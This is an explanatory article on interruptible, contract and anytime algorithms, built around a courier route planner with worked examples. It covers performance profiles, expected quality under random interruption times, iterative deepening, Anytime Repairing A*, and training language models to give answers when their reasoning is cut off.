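# How interruptible reasoning withstands unexpected interruption

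## What an interruption is and what each kind of agent has left when it comes

An anytime algorithm is a procedure whose answer gets better the longer it runs. Computer scientists took up such procedures in the late 1980s for robots, medical advisers and other systems that often have to act before they can work out the best action. Some anytime algorithms can give an answer whenever they are stopped. Others need to know their running time at the start, and may have no answer if they are stopped sooner. Most ordinary programs are neither kind and deliver a single answer at the end. The difference hardly matters when everything goes to plan, but it determines what answer, if any, an agent (a robot or program that chooses actions) has when it is stopped early and without warning.

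For example, a courier is at a depot with twelve parcels. Her planner, a program on her phone, must choose the order of the stops, and the dispatcher may tell her to leave at any moment. If she has no route by then, she delivers the parcels in the order they lie in the bag, which takes 90 minutes. The best route takes 60. The table shows what four planners would have ready at three moments. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

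| Planner | After 2 seconds | After 5 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed computation that needs 8 seconds | nothing | nothing | 60-minute route |
| Contract algorithm set for 10 seconds | nothing | nothing | 61-minute route |
| Contract algorithm set for 5 seconds | nothing | 66-minute route | 66-minute route |
| Interruptible algorithm | 75-minute route | 68-minute route | 63-minute route |

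A *fixed computation* gives one answer when it finishes and nothing before. A *contract algorithm* is an anytime algorithm that must be given its running time at the start and may give nothing if it is stopped sooner. An *interruptible algorithm* is an anytime algorithm that gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and the answer is as good as one would expect for the time used. "Nothing" in the table means that the courier falls back on the *default action*, which here is the order of the bag.

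Boddy and Dean (1989) used a similar example in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*. They imagined a robot that delivers parcels in Manhattan, and tested its planning algorithms on a simulated grid where obstacles fill one point in five. The robot can travel without a planned path by avoiding obstacles as it meets them, but the trip then takes about three times as long as the distance alone would require, compared with 1.07 times as long with a complete path. The path planner works outward from the robot's position, so if planning stops early, the robot follows the finished first stretch and improvises the rest.

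One can write down what such a stop costs. Let the destination be *d* units away, let the robot move at speed *v*, and let the planner take τ seconds to add one unit of path. If planning stops after δ seconds, the planned stretch is δ/τ units long. Boddy and Dean round the two factors to 1 and 3, which makes the expected journey time

(δ/τ + 3(*d* − δ/τ)) / *v*.

For a destination 60 units away at one unit per second, that gives 180 seconds with no plan, 120 with half a path and 60 with a whole one, so half the path brings half the saving. If the planner released its path only on completion, an interruption halfway through planning would leave the robot with the full 180 seconds, even though the planner had done the same work.

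### Interruption, deadline and stopping by choice

From here on, an *interruption* is a stop from outside, at a time the agent does not know in advance, after which it must answer or act at once. The word has a wider meaning in computing. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, writes that programmers traditionally interrupted a program either to abort it because nobody needed the result any more or to suspend it while something more urgent ran, and neither case requires an answer. He adds that an anytime algorithm can also be interrupted because its result is already good enough for whoever wants it. The courier's case is harder, because the dispatcher calls without first looking at the route.

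A *deadline* is a stopping time that the agent knows before it starts. A contract algorithm is designed to use this advance notice. If the dispatcher says "you leave in five seconds", the courier should run the contract algorithm for five seconds and take its 66-minute route, which is faster than the interruptible planner's 68-minute route.

A deadline can turn into an interruption. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach its end. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. Once an object comes into view, the robot can predict when it will arrive, so it has a deadline, though the number of objects it has to handle at once may vary. The analysis assumes that predicted events happen when the robot expects them. If somebody speeds up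 the belt while the robot is still classifying, the object reaches the end earlier than predicted and interrupts the robot's work.

An agent may also decide for itself that it has thought enough. The classic example, from Horvitz's (1987) *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, is an automated system in an intensive-care unit that needs the probability of some condition before it chooses whether to give a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise, and so more valuable, with time, but the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as the delay grows. The product rises to a peak at some time *t*max and then declines, so the system should stop computing and act at *t*max.

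That calculation needs the discount curve. A system that has the curve can work out its stopping time beforehand and give that time to a contract algorithm. It can also let a nearly finished computation finish. The courier with an impatient dispatcher can do neither. So a system that is good at choosing when to stop thinking may still be helpless when somebody else chooses, and its skill at choosing should not be taken as evidence that it can handle interruption.

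### Measuring what is left

*Answer quality* is a number that measures how good an answer is. Zilberstein distinguishes three measures, which behave differently as an algorithm runs. Certainty is how confident we are that the result is correct. Accuracy is how close the result is to the exact answer. Specificity is how detailed the result is, and it applies to algorithms whose results are always correct but become more detailed over time. For the courier, certainty might be the probability that a route reaches every address before closing time, accuracy might be how many minutes longer the route takes than the best one, and specificity might be whether the route lists only districts or individual streets.

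The choice of measure matters because an early answer can score well on one and badly on another. "Start with the northern district" may be correct but too vague to drive by. An answer's usefulness also depends on more than its quality. Horvitz points out that the value of an imprecise probability depends on the decision it is for. If the treatment would be the same at 70% and at 90%, more precision within that range doesn't help.

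A *performance profile* gives quality as a function of computation time, either as an expected value or as a whole distribution. Dean and Boddy sort profiles by shape. The one they call "one-shot improvement" describes the fixed computation: for some time τ and some value κ, the utility after δ seconds of thought is

0 if δ < τ, and κ if δ ≥ τ.

They add in a footnote that one can treat such a procedure as producing the null reaction until τ, with a utility of zero. Their "diminishing returns" profile is a continuous rising curve whose slope never increases, so each second adds at least as much as the next. The profile of the interruptible planner in the table has roughly this shape. Its plan saves 15 minutes against the default after the first two seconds, 7 more after the next three and 5 more after the last five.

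Profiles mostly come from measurement. Boddy and Dean ran their algorithms on many random grids because they said they had no other way to determine how the algorithms would behave. Their tour planner reorders stops by exchanging pairs of links, and when it ran to completion, its tours were on average within 2% of the shortest. That average describes many runs, but a particular courier may face an instance on which the planner does worse. For someone who will be interrupted only once, the variation around the profile can matter as much as the profile itself.

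*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) defines the profile differently for the two kinds of algorithm. For an interruptible algorithm, the profile at time *t* is the quality of the answer it returns if stopped at *t*. For a contract algorithm, it is the quality after time *t* when the algorithm was given *t* in advance. A single run of an interruptible algorithm therefore moves along its whole curve, while each point on a contract algorithm's curve belongs to a different run. The contract planner in the table produces a 66-minute route when given five seconds and a 61-minute route when given ten. Halfway through the ten-second run it has no route at all, even though its curve shows 66 minutes at five seconds.

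*Graceful degradation* means that quality falls gradually as the available time shrinks. Horvitz defines it for the value of the result and asks for a continuous decline. Because computers work in discrete steps, he also allows a weaker condition, under which the value may change by at most ε when the available time changes by a small amount δ. The fixed computation fails this condition badly, since the courier loses 30 minutes if it is stopped just before the eighth second rather than just after.

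A claim of graceful degradation may refer to shorter deadlines set in advance or to unexpected interruptions. A contract algorithm can degrade gracefully as its deadline gets shorter, giving a slightly worse route when told it has five seconds instead of ten, yet fail badly if it is told it has ten seconds and is interrupted after five. A test that varies only the announced time limit will not reveal this.

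### Where the terms come from

Horvitz's 1987 paper was largely a criticism of how computer scientists valued results. He argued that algorithm theorists treated a program's work as worthless unless it found the solution. They therefore asked how long a program takes to terminate, although in many real settings it is more useful to ask how good a solution it can find in the time available. He called his alternative "timewise refinement" and, in a revised version of the paper, "flexible computation."

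Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" a year later. They wanted procedures that a robot can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that give some answer whenever they terminate, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. They said the last two properties distinguished the new class from traditional algorithms. In a footnote, they described Horvitz's conclusions as entirely compatible with their own.

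The wording in their 1989 paper is slightly different. Anytime algorithms there "return some answer for any allocation of computation time", and are expected to return better ones when they have more. A contract algorithm satisfies this wording because it returns an answer whether it is allocated two seconds, five or ten. The 1988 wording required an answer at two seconds even when the allocation was ten, which a contract algorithm cannot guarantee.

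In *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991), Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms and introduced those names, which are still used. Both trade time for quality, but only interruptible algorithms keep their specified quality when stopped unexpectedly. They also showed that a simple construction makes any contract algorithm interruptible, increasing its running time by a constant factor.

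### Why the two kinds are not interchangeable

Every interruptible algorithm is also a contract algorithm. It can fulfil a contract for *t* seconds by running for *t* seconds and returning the answer it has by then. Its profile shows how good that answer will be, and the advance notice goes unused.

The reverse fails because a contract algorithm does use the notice. As Bernstein and colleagues put it, such algorithms set internal parameters so that a solution appears before the time is up. Zilberstein works through a small case that shows how this leads to an empty hand. Suppose one module feeds another, as diagnosis feeds treatment in an automated repair system. Suppose also that a module which runs for *t* seconds reaches quality 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is λ₁ for the first module and λ₂ for the second, and that the quality of the whole is the sum of the two. With *t* seconds in total and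 *x* of them for the first module, one has to maximise

(1 − e^(−λ₁*x*)) + (1 − e^(−λ₂(*t*−*x*))).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = (λ₂*t* + ln λ₁ − ln λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

provided that this lies between 0 and *t*. The best split depends on the total. If the modules improve at the same rate, each should get half, so a ten-second contract spends its first five seconds entirely on diagnosis. An interruption at four seconds finds a rather good diagnosis and no treatment at all. A four-second contract would have moved on after two seconds and had both.

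The ten-second plan is, by construction, the best plan for ten seconds, but an interruption ruins it because the plan delays usable output to get a better result later. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) note in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that many AI techniques give useful contract algorithms that are not interruptible, so such plans are not rare.

### Early answers and fast answers

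As it applies to interruption, the theory's central claim is that robustness depends on when usable answers become available, and that speed helps only to the extent that it makes them available sooner. An answer is usable if acting on it beats the default action. Buying a faster computer is therefore only sometimes the right response.

If the dispatcher's call is equally likely to come at two, five or ten seconds, the courier's round takes 90, 90 or 60 minutes with the fixed computation, an average of 80. With the interruptible planner it takes 75, 68 or 63 minutes, an average of just under 69, although that planner never finds the best route. Doubling the speed of the fixed computation, so that it finishes in four seconds, lowers its average to 70 minutes, still slightly worse than the interruptible planner at its original speed. The fixed computation does better only when it runs more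 than four times as fast, because it then finishes before the earliest possible call and the round always takes 60 minutes.

This fits Dean and Boddy's remark that one-shot procedures do well in two cases. In the first, the time available varies little, the procedure is tuned to the average time, and other events are unlikely to compete for the processor. In the second, a nearly optimal answer takes only a small part of the average time available. In either case the answer is normally ready before the interruption.

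The claim is falsifiable, which counts in its favour. Suppose two systems finish at the same time with equally good answers, but only one has usable answers along the way. If both are stopped at times they cannot foresee and lose the same amount, the claim is wrong for that kind of system, whether it is a route planner or a language model cut off mid-reasoning.

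## Deciding whether an agent should be interruptible

Producing early answers is useful only if the agent is likely enough to be stopped early, and it usually slows the agent down. If we know how fast the agent's answer improves and how likely the agent is to be stopped at each moment, we can calculate whether the early answers are worth the lost speed.

Let *q*(*t*) be the quality of the answer the agent would give after *t* seconds of thought, with *q*(0) = 0. The zero stands for the default action, so *q* measures what thinking has added to it. The interruption comes at a random time *T*. By then the agent has collected every improvement it made before *T* and none of the later ones. An improvement due at time *t* therefore counts only if *T* is later than *t*, which has probability P(*T* > *t*), the survival probability. Averaging over all possible interruption times gives

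E[*q*(*T*)] = ∫₀^∞ *q*′(*t*) P(*T* > *t*) d*t*,

where *q*′(*t*) is the rate of improvement at time *t*. Each improvement contributes its size multiplied by the chance that the agent is still thinking when it arrives. A fixed computation has only one improvement, of size κ at time τ, so its expected quality is κ times the probability that the interruption doesn't come before τ. (An answer that finishes at the very moment of the interruption counts as finished.)

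The courier also saves more time on average with the interruptible planner. It saves 15 minutes by the earliest possible call, 7 more if the call doesn't come at two seconds, and another 5 if it doesn't come at five seconds either. The expected saving is 15 + 7 × ⅔ + 5 × ⅓, or a little over 21 minutes. The fixed computation saves 30 minutes with probability ⅓, or 10 minutes on average.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a discrete version of this calculation. Their agent runs several decision procedures in turn and acts on the best completed one when a random deadline arrives. They multiply the quality available in each interval by the probability that the deadline falls there, and add up the products. Grouping the same terms by improvement instead of by interval gives the survival-weighted form. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is the best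 one its hardware could run in its environment. The choice between designs should likewise depend on how each program performs across all the interruptions it is likely to meet, since either design can do badly in a single interruption.

### How the timing of interruptions changes the answer

Suppose a fixed computation reaches quality 1 after 10 seconds. One interruptible algorithm improves at a constant rate and reaches quality 1 after 20 seconds. Another also takes 20 seconds but makes most of its progress early, with quality 1 − (1 − *t*/20)² after *t* seconds. All three algorithms are hypothetical, and their scores are calculated rather than measured.

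| When the interruption comes | Fixed, done at 10 s | Steady climb to 20 s | Fast start, done at 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 10 s | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Uniform between 0 and 20 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Increasingly likely up to 20 s (density *t*/200) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Exactly 10 s | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the interruption time is exponential, an interruption in the next second is equally likely however long the agent has already waited. The probability of reaching time *t* uninterrupted is then e^(−*t*/10). The fixed computation scores e^(−1), or 0.37. The steady climber is half as fast but scores higher, at (1 − e^(−2))/2, or 0.43.

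Splitting the fixed computation's single improvement at 10 seconds into two halves, one at 5 seconds and the other at 15, shows why. Under the exponential distribution, the survival probabilities at those times are 0.61 and 0.22. Their average is 0.41, compared with 0.37 at 10 seconds, so the early half gains more than the late half loses. This happens wherever the survival curve is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In the third row the curve is concave, meaning that it falls slowly at first and then ever faster. The survival probabilities there are 0.94 and 0.44. Their average is 0.69, compared with 0.75 at 10 seconds, so splitting the improvement reduces quality. The uniform distribution has a straight survival curve, so the fixed computation and the steady climber tie.

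When two designs' improvements arrive at the same time on average, spreading them out is better than concentrating them if early interruptions are more common than late ones, and worse if late ones are more common. The steady climber's improvements arrive after 10 seconds on average, exactly when the fixed computation finishes. The fast starter's arrive after 6.7 seconds on average, which is why it also does better in the third row, even though the curve there favours concentration.

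The last row is an extreme case in which survival stays at one until 10 seconds and then drops to zero. The fixed computation finishes just in time. If it needed 10.1 seconds, it would score zero, while the other two scores would stay the same.

Competition for the processor has a similar effect to interruption. Suppose the robot at the conveyor belt has ten seconds to classify two objects. If each classification takes eight seconds and gives no result until it finishes, the robot has to abandon one object. If it uses procedures that improve gradually, it can spend five seconds on each. Dean and Boddy show that when returns diminish, an agent can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by giving each small slice of time to the task where it currently adds most. Their analysis assumes that switching between tasks takes almost no time.

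### When a late answer is worth less

So far we have assumed that an answer is worth the same whenever it arrives. Horvitz splits the value of a computation into the value of the action it leads to and the loss caused by the reasoning itself, including the loss from delay. Zilberstein notes that a utility function generalises both deadlines and goals. It can lower an answer's value gradually instead of cutting it off at a deadline, and it can give credit for a partly achieved goal.

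In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) describe a way to measure the harm of delay in emergency medicine. They ask a decision maker to imagine a treatment that cures an acute illness instantly but carries a probability *p* of immediate, painless death, and to say what *p* would make him indifferent between that gamble and ordinary treatment at time *t*. The rise in *p* as *t* grows measures the harm of waiting, in units of a one-in-a-million chance of death. They fit the answers with simple curves, such as exponential decay, *u*(*t*) = *u*(0)e^(−*kt*), or a linear decline to zero.

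Their program, Protos, used such curves to decide how long to compute. In one example it had to choose whether to give a patient dangerous ventilation therapy. It calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of a life-threatening respiratory condition. As it worked, the bounds tightened, but the benefit of treating the condition fell, so the probability needed to justify the therapy rose. After 20 seconds Protos estimated that further computation was no longer worth the delay, and recommended against the therapy. The full calculation, finished afterwards, supported the same choice. One simplified case is weak evidence of how often a partial analysis would agree with a complete one.

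The formula still applies if one replaces quality with the value of acting at time *t*, which may be quality multiplied by a decay factor. Suppose that this factor is e^(−*t*/20) and that interruption times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds. The fixed computation, acting as soon as it finishes, now scores 0.22 and the steady climber 0.23. The climber always has an answer available, but its lead has almost gone because its answers improve slowly while losing value. The fast starter scores 0.34 if it stops by itself after about 12 seconds, when its value peaks.

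The risk of interruption doesn't change that stopping point. If someone interrupts an interruptible algorithm before the peak, it is no worse off than if it had chosen to stop then, so it may as well continue. A contract algorithm has to commit to a running time, and the risk of interruption matters a great deal to that decision.

### Risk aversion

When *T* is uniform between 0 and 20 seconds, the fixed computation and the steady climber both average 0.5, but most people would prefer one to the other. The fixed computation gives nothing half the time and a perfect answer the other half. The steady climber's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.25 only a quarter of the time.

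A risk-averse user values the step from nothing to a mediocre answer more than the step from mediocre to perfect. If she values an answer at the square root of its quality, the fixed computation still scores 0.5, while the steady climber scores 0.67. With exponentially distributed interruption times, the gap widens to 0.37 against 0.60. The utilities that Horvitz and Rutledge obtain from a gamble already include the decision maker's attitude to risk, so quality measured on such a scale can be averaged without further correction.

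Some users have the opposite preference. If an answer is useless below a quality of 0.9, the steady climber gives a useful answer only if it runs for at least 18 seconds, which happens one time in ten under the uniform distribution, while the fixed computation gives one half the time.

### Tasks that need a complete answer

For some tasks, such as proving a theorem or finding a password, a partial result is useless. A program's ability to report its progress makes no difference for these tasks, because nobody can act on the report. The only sensible aim is to maximise the chance of finishing in time.

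*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Ruml, 2019) studies how a planner with several unfinished plans should divide its processor time to make success most likely. One plan might begin with catching the 9:47 bus, and it becomes useless if the planner is still working on it at 9:48. For each plan, the planner has a probability that the plan will succeed at all, and distributions for how much more computing time it needs and when it will expire. Spreading effort over every plan can be a mistake, since each then gets less time.

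I would not conclude that the survival-weighted formula is irrelevant here.

If the finishing time is uncertain, the chance of success by time *t* rises gradually even though each run is all-or-nothing, and that chance can serve as *q*(*t*). Suppose a forgotten password is one of 100 candidates, each takes a second to test, and the ten likeliest have a combined 60% chance of including it. Testing those ten first gives a 60% chance of success within ten seconds, compared with 10% for a random order. The order of work can therefore protect against interruption on average, but a run interrupted before it finds the password still produces nothing.

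People may also declare a task all-or-nothing too quickly. Horvitz's example is sorting, where even a partly sorted file can be useful.

### Answers that are worse than none

An agent that always answers can be worse than one that stays silent if its early answers do harm. For example, a half-finished diagnosis may lead a doctor to treat the wrong disease. Suppose the steady climber starts at −1 instead of 0, passes 0 at 10 seconds and reaches 1 at 20. If interruption times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, its expected score is −0.14, compared with 0 for a silent agent.

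The obvious remedy is to let the agent abstain and take the default action whenever its answer is worse than the default. This raises the score from −0.14 to 0.23, which removes the harm but is still below the fixed computation's 0.37. An agent also loses most of its appeal if it has to abstain for its first ten seconds.

Abstention also requires the agent to detect when its answer is bad, but a performance profile gives only the expected quality. Protos had a better test in some cases, when both its bounds lay on the same side of the probability needed to justify treatment. Further calculation could not then change the decision, so Protos could safely act on an unfinished result.

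A good default weakens the case for interruptibility in the same way. Horvitz notes that under severe time pressure a general default policy may be more valuable than a computed result, and he suggests using idle time to prepare such policies. If sorting the courier's parcels at the depot cuts the default round from 90 minutes to 75, the fixed computation's average falls from 80 minutes to 70. The interruptible planner's average stays just under 69, so sorting the parcels saves nearly as much time as replacing the planner.

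### Deadlines that the agent knows

An agent that knows its deadline has no reason to accept the overhead of producing early answers. Zilberstein recommends contract algorithms when the change in utility over time is predictable, and interruptible ones when the world changes quickly and unpredictably.

A small chance of an early call is a weak argument for an interruptible design, unless an empty result would be disastrous. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds, but with probability ε the call comes early, at a time drawn uniformly from those 10 seconds. The fixed computation then scores 1 − ε on average. The steady climber beats it only when ε exceeds two thirds, and the fast starter only when ε exceeds three eighths.

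Uncertainty about the computation's own running time is more dangerous. If the computation is equally likely to take any time from 9 to 11 seconds, an agent with a known deadline of exactly 10 seconds will have no result half the time. A contract algorithm avoids this problem because it fits its work to the time it is given.

### The price of staying interruptible

Horvitz concedes that methods with smoothly improving results typically take longer to solve a problem completely, because producing useful partial results takes extra time. For example, Horvitz and Rutledge report that other algorithms could finish the inference problems in their two medical networks, of 37 and 81 variables, faster than their own incremental method. They kept the incremental method because its gradual convergence let them study the trade-off, and they expected it to be useful mainly on larger networks.

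The acceptable slowdown depends on how soon interruptions come. If the time until interruption is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, the steady climber can take up to about 2.5 times as long as the ten-second fixed computation before it loses its advantage. With a mean of 5 seconds it can take about 3.7 times as long, and with a mean of 40 seconds only about 2.1 times. The standard way of making a contract algorithm interruptible can make it take four times as long, so the conversion is not always worthwhile.

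For language models, some of the drawbacks of interruptibility arise in training. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to give good answers to mathematics problems even when they cut off its reasoning trace, the text it writes while thinking. They cut each trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens (word pieces), asked for an answer at each point, and rewarded the model according to its average score, weighted by the assumed probability of each cut-off. This is another form of the survival-weighted formula. With equal weights, a token written before the first cut-off can affect all four scores, while one written after 6,000 tokens can affect only the last, which carries a quarter of the weight.

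Training took less than 10% longer than with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. Each answer was limited to 128 tokens, while a trace could run to thousands. The new method scored higher than GRPO at every thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed for the trace. But a variant that Qi and colleagues trained only for the full 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO at every budget, so much of the gain came from other changes to the training method. Comparing their own variants gives better evidence of whether preparing for early cut-offs hurts performance at full length. Equal weights gave the best results at small budgets, and all the variants performed about the same at large ones. For this model and these problems, the preparation seems to have done little harm at full length.

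The choice of weights is disputable. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) uses the same kind of objective but criticises Qi and colleagues for fixing the distribution of budgets in advance, since a fixed distribution cannot adapt as the model improves. Adapting it may well help training, but the weights used to judge the finished system should reflect when users or servers actually cut it off. Those times don't change just because the model gets better at mathematics.

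### Conditions for choosing

An interruptible algorithm is better when its early answers beat the default action, interruptions often come before a fixed computation would finish, and its slowdown is below the break-even point for those interruptions. Risk aversion and a quality curve that rises fastest at the start both strengthen the case for it.

A fixed computation is better in any of these situations:

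- It almost always finishes before the stop, either because it is fast or because stops come late.
- Only a complete answer has value, and the interruptible alternative would take longer to produce one.
- The default is already so good that early answers add little to it.

If the agent knows its deadline but the time allowed varies from case to case, a contract algorithm is usually preferable to both. If the designer knows only the distribution of stopping times, a sequence of contract runs fitted to that distribution may be enough. If nobody can estimate the distribution, the designer can't reliably calculate an expected score and needs a guarantee that holds for every possible interruption time.

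## Building a computation that always has an answer ready

Many programs are already close to being interruptible. *KAYROS* (2026), a paper on delivery routes with travel times that vary over the day, notes that most practical optimisation methods produce successively better solutions as they run. To make these methods interruptible, programmers mostly need to ensure that the first solution arrives early and that the best one so far is kept safe while the search continues.

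### The design steps

For the courier's planner, the steps are these:

1. Produce a cheap first answer. The planner can always send the courier to the nearest address she has not yet visited. For twelve parcels that means looking up 78 distances, whereas there are 479 million possible orders.
2. Store the best answer found so far apart from the working state. The planner tries out changes on a copy, which may be half rearranged and useless to drive by, and leaves the stored route alone.
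3. Replace the stored answer only in a single completed step. The planner first finishes the new route and its score, then switches one reference from the old pair to the new one.
4. Do the work with the largest expected gain first, counting gain per second of work.
5. Keep a measure of quality that the agent can read at any moment.

The order of work matters even when the planner would eventually do all of it. Suppose rearranging the city-centre stops should save 6 minutes and takes 3 seconds to work out, while swapping the last two stops should save 2 minutes and takes half a second. If the dispatcher's call is equally likely at any time in the next ten seconds, starting with the swap saves 5.8 minutes on average, and starting with the city centre saves 5.5. The swap goes first because it saves 4 minutes per second of work, compared with 2 for the city-centre change.

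The planner can easily add up how long its route takes, but that doesn't show how much better a route could be. The shortest network of roads connecting the depot with all twelve addresses provides a lower bound. It can't be longer than the best round trip, because removing one leg from that trip leaves such a network. If the network measures 50 minutes and the stored route takes 66, the stored route is at most 32% longer than the best one. The actual difference is 10%, since the best route takes 60 minutes, but the planner hasn't computed that route.

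### What Zilberstein asks of an anytime algorithm

In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), Zilberstein lists seven desirable properties. Each of them protects against a different kind of loss.

| Property | Meaning | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quality | Someone can determine precisely how good an answer is | Nobody can draw up a performance profile or work out what an early stop costs |
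| Recognisable quality | The program can determine this quickly while it runs | The agent can't tell whether the answer in hand beats the default action |
| Monotonicity | Quality never falls as time passes | A later interruption may find a worse answer |
| Consistency | Quality depends closely on the time used, with little variation between runs | The average profile is a poor guide to the one run that someone interrupts |
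| Diminishing returns | The largest improvements come first | An early interruption costs most of the value |
| Interruptibility | The program gives some answer whenever it stops | An early interruption leaves nothing |
| Preemptibility | One can suspend and resume the program with little overhead | A brief interruption destroys work that the agent could have continued |

The quality of an answer can be measurable without being recognisable when the answer is needed. A researcher can compute the best route overnight and then measure how far the planner's routes fall short of it. The planner doesn't have the best route while the courier is waiting, so the quality of its own route isn't recognisable unless it has a bound on how good the best route could be.

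Zilberstein notes that recognisable quality provides monotonicity with almost no extra work, because a program that can compare its answers can return the best instead of the latest. It doesn't need to know the optimum to do this. *Branches* (2024) describes a search for small, accurate decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions that classify data). When time runs out, the search returns the best tree it has found by its own scoring rule, but it doesn't guarantee how close that tree is to the best possible one. An agent using this search can safely improve its answer but has little basis for deciding whether to trust it.

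A designer can only partly control diminishing returns. *Literati*, another decision-tree search, always has a usable tree because it starts with one that makes no splits. But *Literati* (2026) reports that the basic version needed substantial search to find a good tree. The poor early tree also slowed the search, because a program can discard only options that cannot lead to a better solution than its current one. A bad solution lets it discard very little, so a good early answer is useful even to an agent that nobody interrupts.

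### Iterative deepening

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. If it searches straight to a depth of five moves and someone stops it halfway, it may have examined a few of its options thoroughly and the rest not at all. *Iterative deepening* avoids this by searching every option to depth 1, then starting again to depth 2, then depth 3, and storing the best move found after each search. If someone stops the program mid-search, it plays the move stored from the last complete search.

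Starting again each time adds little work because the shallow searches are tiny compared with the deep ones. The table assumes that every position allows 10 moves and that the program examines 10,000 positions per second.

| Depth | Positions in this search | Positions in all searches so far | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 s |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 0.012 s |
| 3 | 1,110 | 1,230 | 0.12 s |
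| 4 | 11,110 | 12,340 | 1.2 s |
| 5 | 111,110 | 123,450 | 12.3 s |

All five searches together examine 123,450 positions, 11% more than the depth-5 search alone. If each position has *b* moves (the branching factor), the total approaches *b*/(*b* − 1) times the number of positions examined in the last search. That ratio is 10/9 here but would be 2 with two moves per position, so the earlier searches add proportionally more work in narrow trees.

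If the search is interrupted after 10 seconds, iterative deepening can return its depth-4 move. A program that goes straight to depth 5 needs 11.1 seconds, so it has no move to return. Going straight to depth 5 does better only if the interruption comes between 11.1 and 12.3 seconds, when that search has finished and iterative deepening has not yet completed depth 5.

Stopping at ten seconds wastes most of the work, because 8.8 of those seconds went into a depth-5 search that never finished. The program can recover some of this work by starting each search with the move the previous search ranked best. Once it has that move's depth-5 score, it can switch to any move with a higher depth-5 score, even if some moves remain unexamined. Until then it has no valid comparison, because depth-4 and depth-5 scores measure different things.

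The shallow searches can also make up for the time they take. Chess programs skip lines of play that cannot affect their choice, and they can skip far more when they look at the best moves first. The previous search gives them a good guess at which moves those are.

Depth is only a proxy for quality, though. A deeper search usually picks a better move, but it can still be misled by a position that looks good at depth 5 and bad at depth 6. Iterative deepening guarantees that the depth never decreases, which is weaker than Zilberstein's monotonicity.

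### Anytime Repairing A*

Route planners often use A* (pronounced "A star"), a search that works outward from the start. For each place *s* it reaches, it records the distance *g*(*s*) travelled from the start and estimates the distance *h*(*s*) left to the goal. Straight-line distance is a common estimate because it is never too high. A* always explores the place with the lowest *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*) next, and the first route it completes is the shortest. On a large map that can take a long time, and until then A* is a fixed computation.

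Multiplying the estimate by a factor ε greater than 1 makes the search greedier. It now explores the place with the lowest *g*(*s*) + ε*h*(*s*), so it heads for places that seem close to the goal and usually finishes much sooner. The route may not be the best, but its cost is at most ε times the optimum. To see why, let *C* be the cost of the best route. Unless the search has already found that route, some place *s* on it is still waiting for exploration, and in the simplest version the search has reached *s* as cheaply as possible. The score of *s* is

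*g*(*s*) + ε*h*(*s*) ≤ ε(*g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)) ≤ ε*C*.

The search takes the lowest score first, so a route that it accepts ahead of *s* cannot cost more than ε*C*.

In *ARA* (2003), Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun turned this into an interruptible algorithm, Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*). It finds a route with a large ε, publishes it, lowers ε, improves the route and publishes again, until ε reaches 1 or the program can prove its route is optimal. Each pass reuses the path costs that earlier passes computed correctly. If a pass finds a lower-cost path to a place it has already explored, it puts that place on a list for the next pass instead of exploring it again immediately.

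In this invented example, with times in minutes, a van can get from a depot to a customer by way of a quay or a bridge. The quay is almost opposite the customer, but a river lies between them.

| Place | Drive from the depot | Estimate to the customer | Actual drive to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quay | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Bridge | 2 | 5 | 6 |

With ε = 3, the quay scores 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 and the bridge 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. The search explores the quay first and finds a ten-minute route. Any route it has missed must go over the bridge and take at least 2 + 5 = 7 minutes. The program can therefore publish the ten-minute route with a guarantee that it takes at most 10/7 (about 1.43) times as long as the best one. This bound is much tighter than the initial factor of 3.

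Then the program lowers ε to 1.5. The bridge's score drops to 9.5, which is below the 10 minutes of the route already found, so the search explores the bridge and finds an eight-minute route. Nothing else remains to explore, so this route is the best. The second pass explored one place, whereas a new search with ε = 1.5 would have explored the depot, the quay and the bridge. If somebody interrupts the second pass, the van takes the ten-minute route.

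Likhachev and colleagues illustrate the saving on a small grid. Their second pass explored 1 cell, compared with 15 for a new search with the same ε. All three passes together explored 23 cells, compared with 20 for a single optimal search. On a simulated robot arm with six joints, ARA* had its first plan after about 0.05 seconds, while a search for the optimal plan ran out of memory. In an easier setting where both could finish, ARA* took 5.5 minutes to reach a provably optimal plan and ordinary A* took 5.3. This overhead of about 4% is far below the twofold or greater slowdowns at which interruptibility stopped being worthwhile in the earlier examples, although it comes from a single problem.

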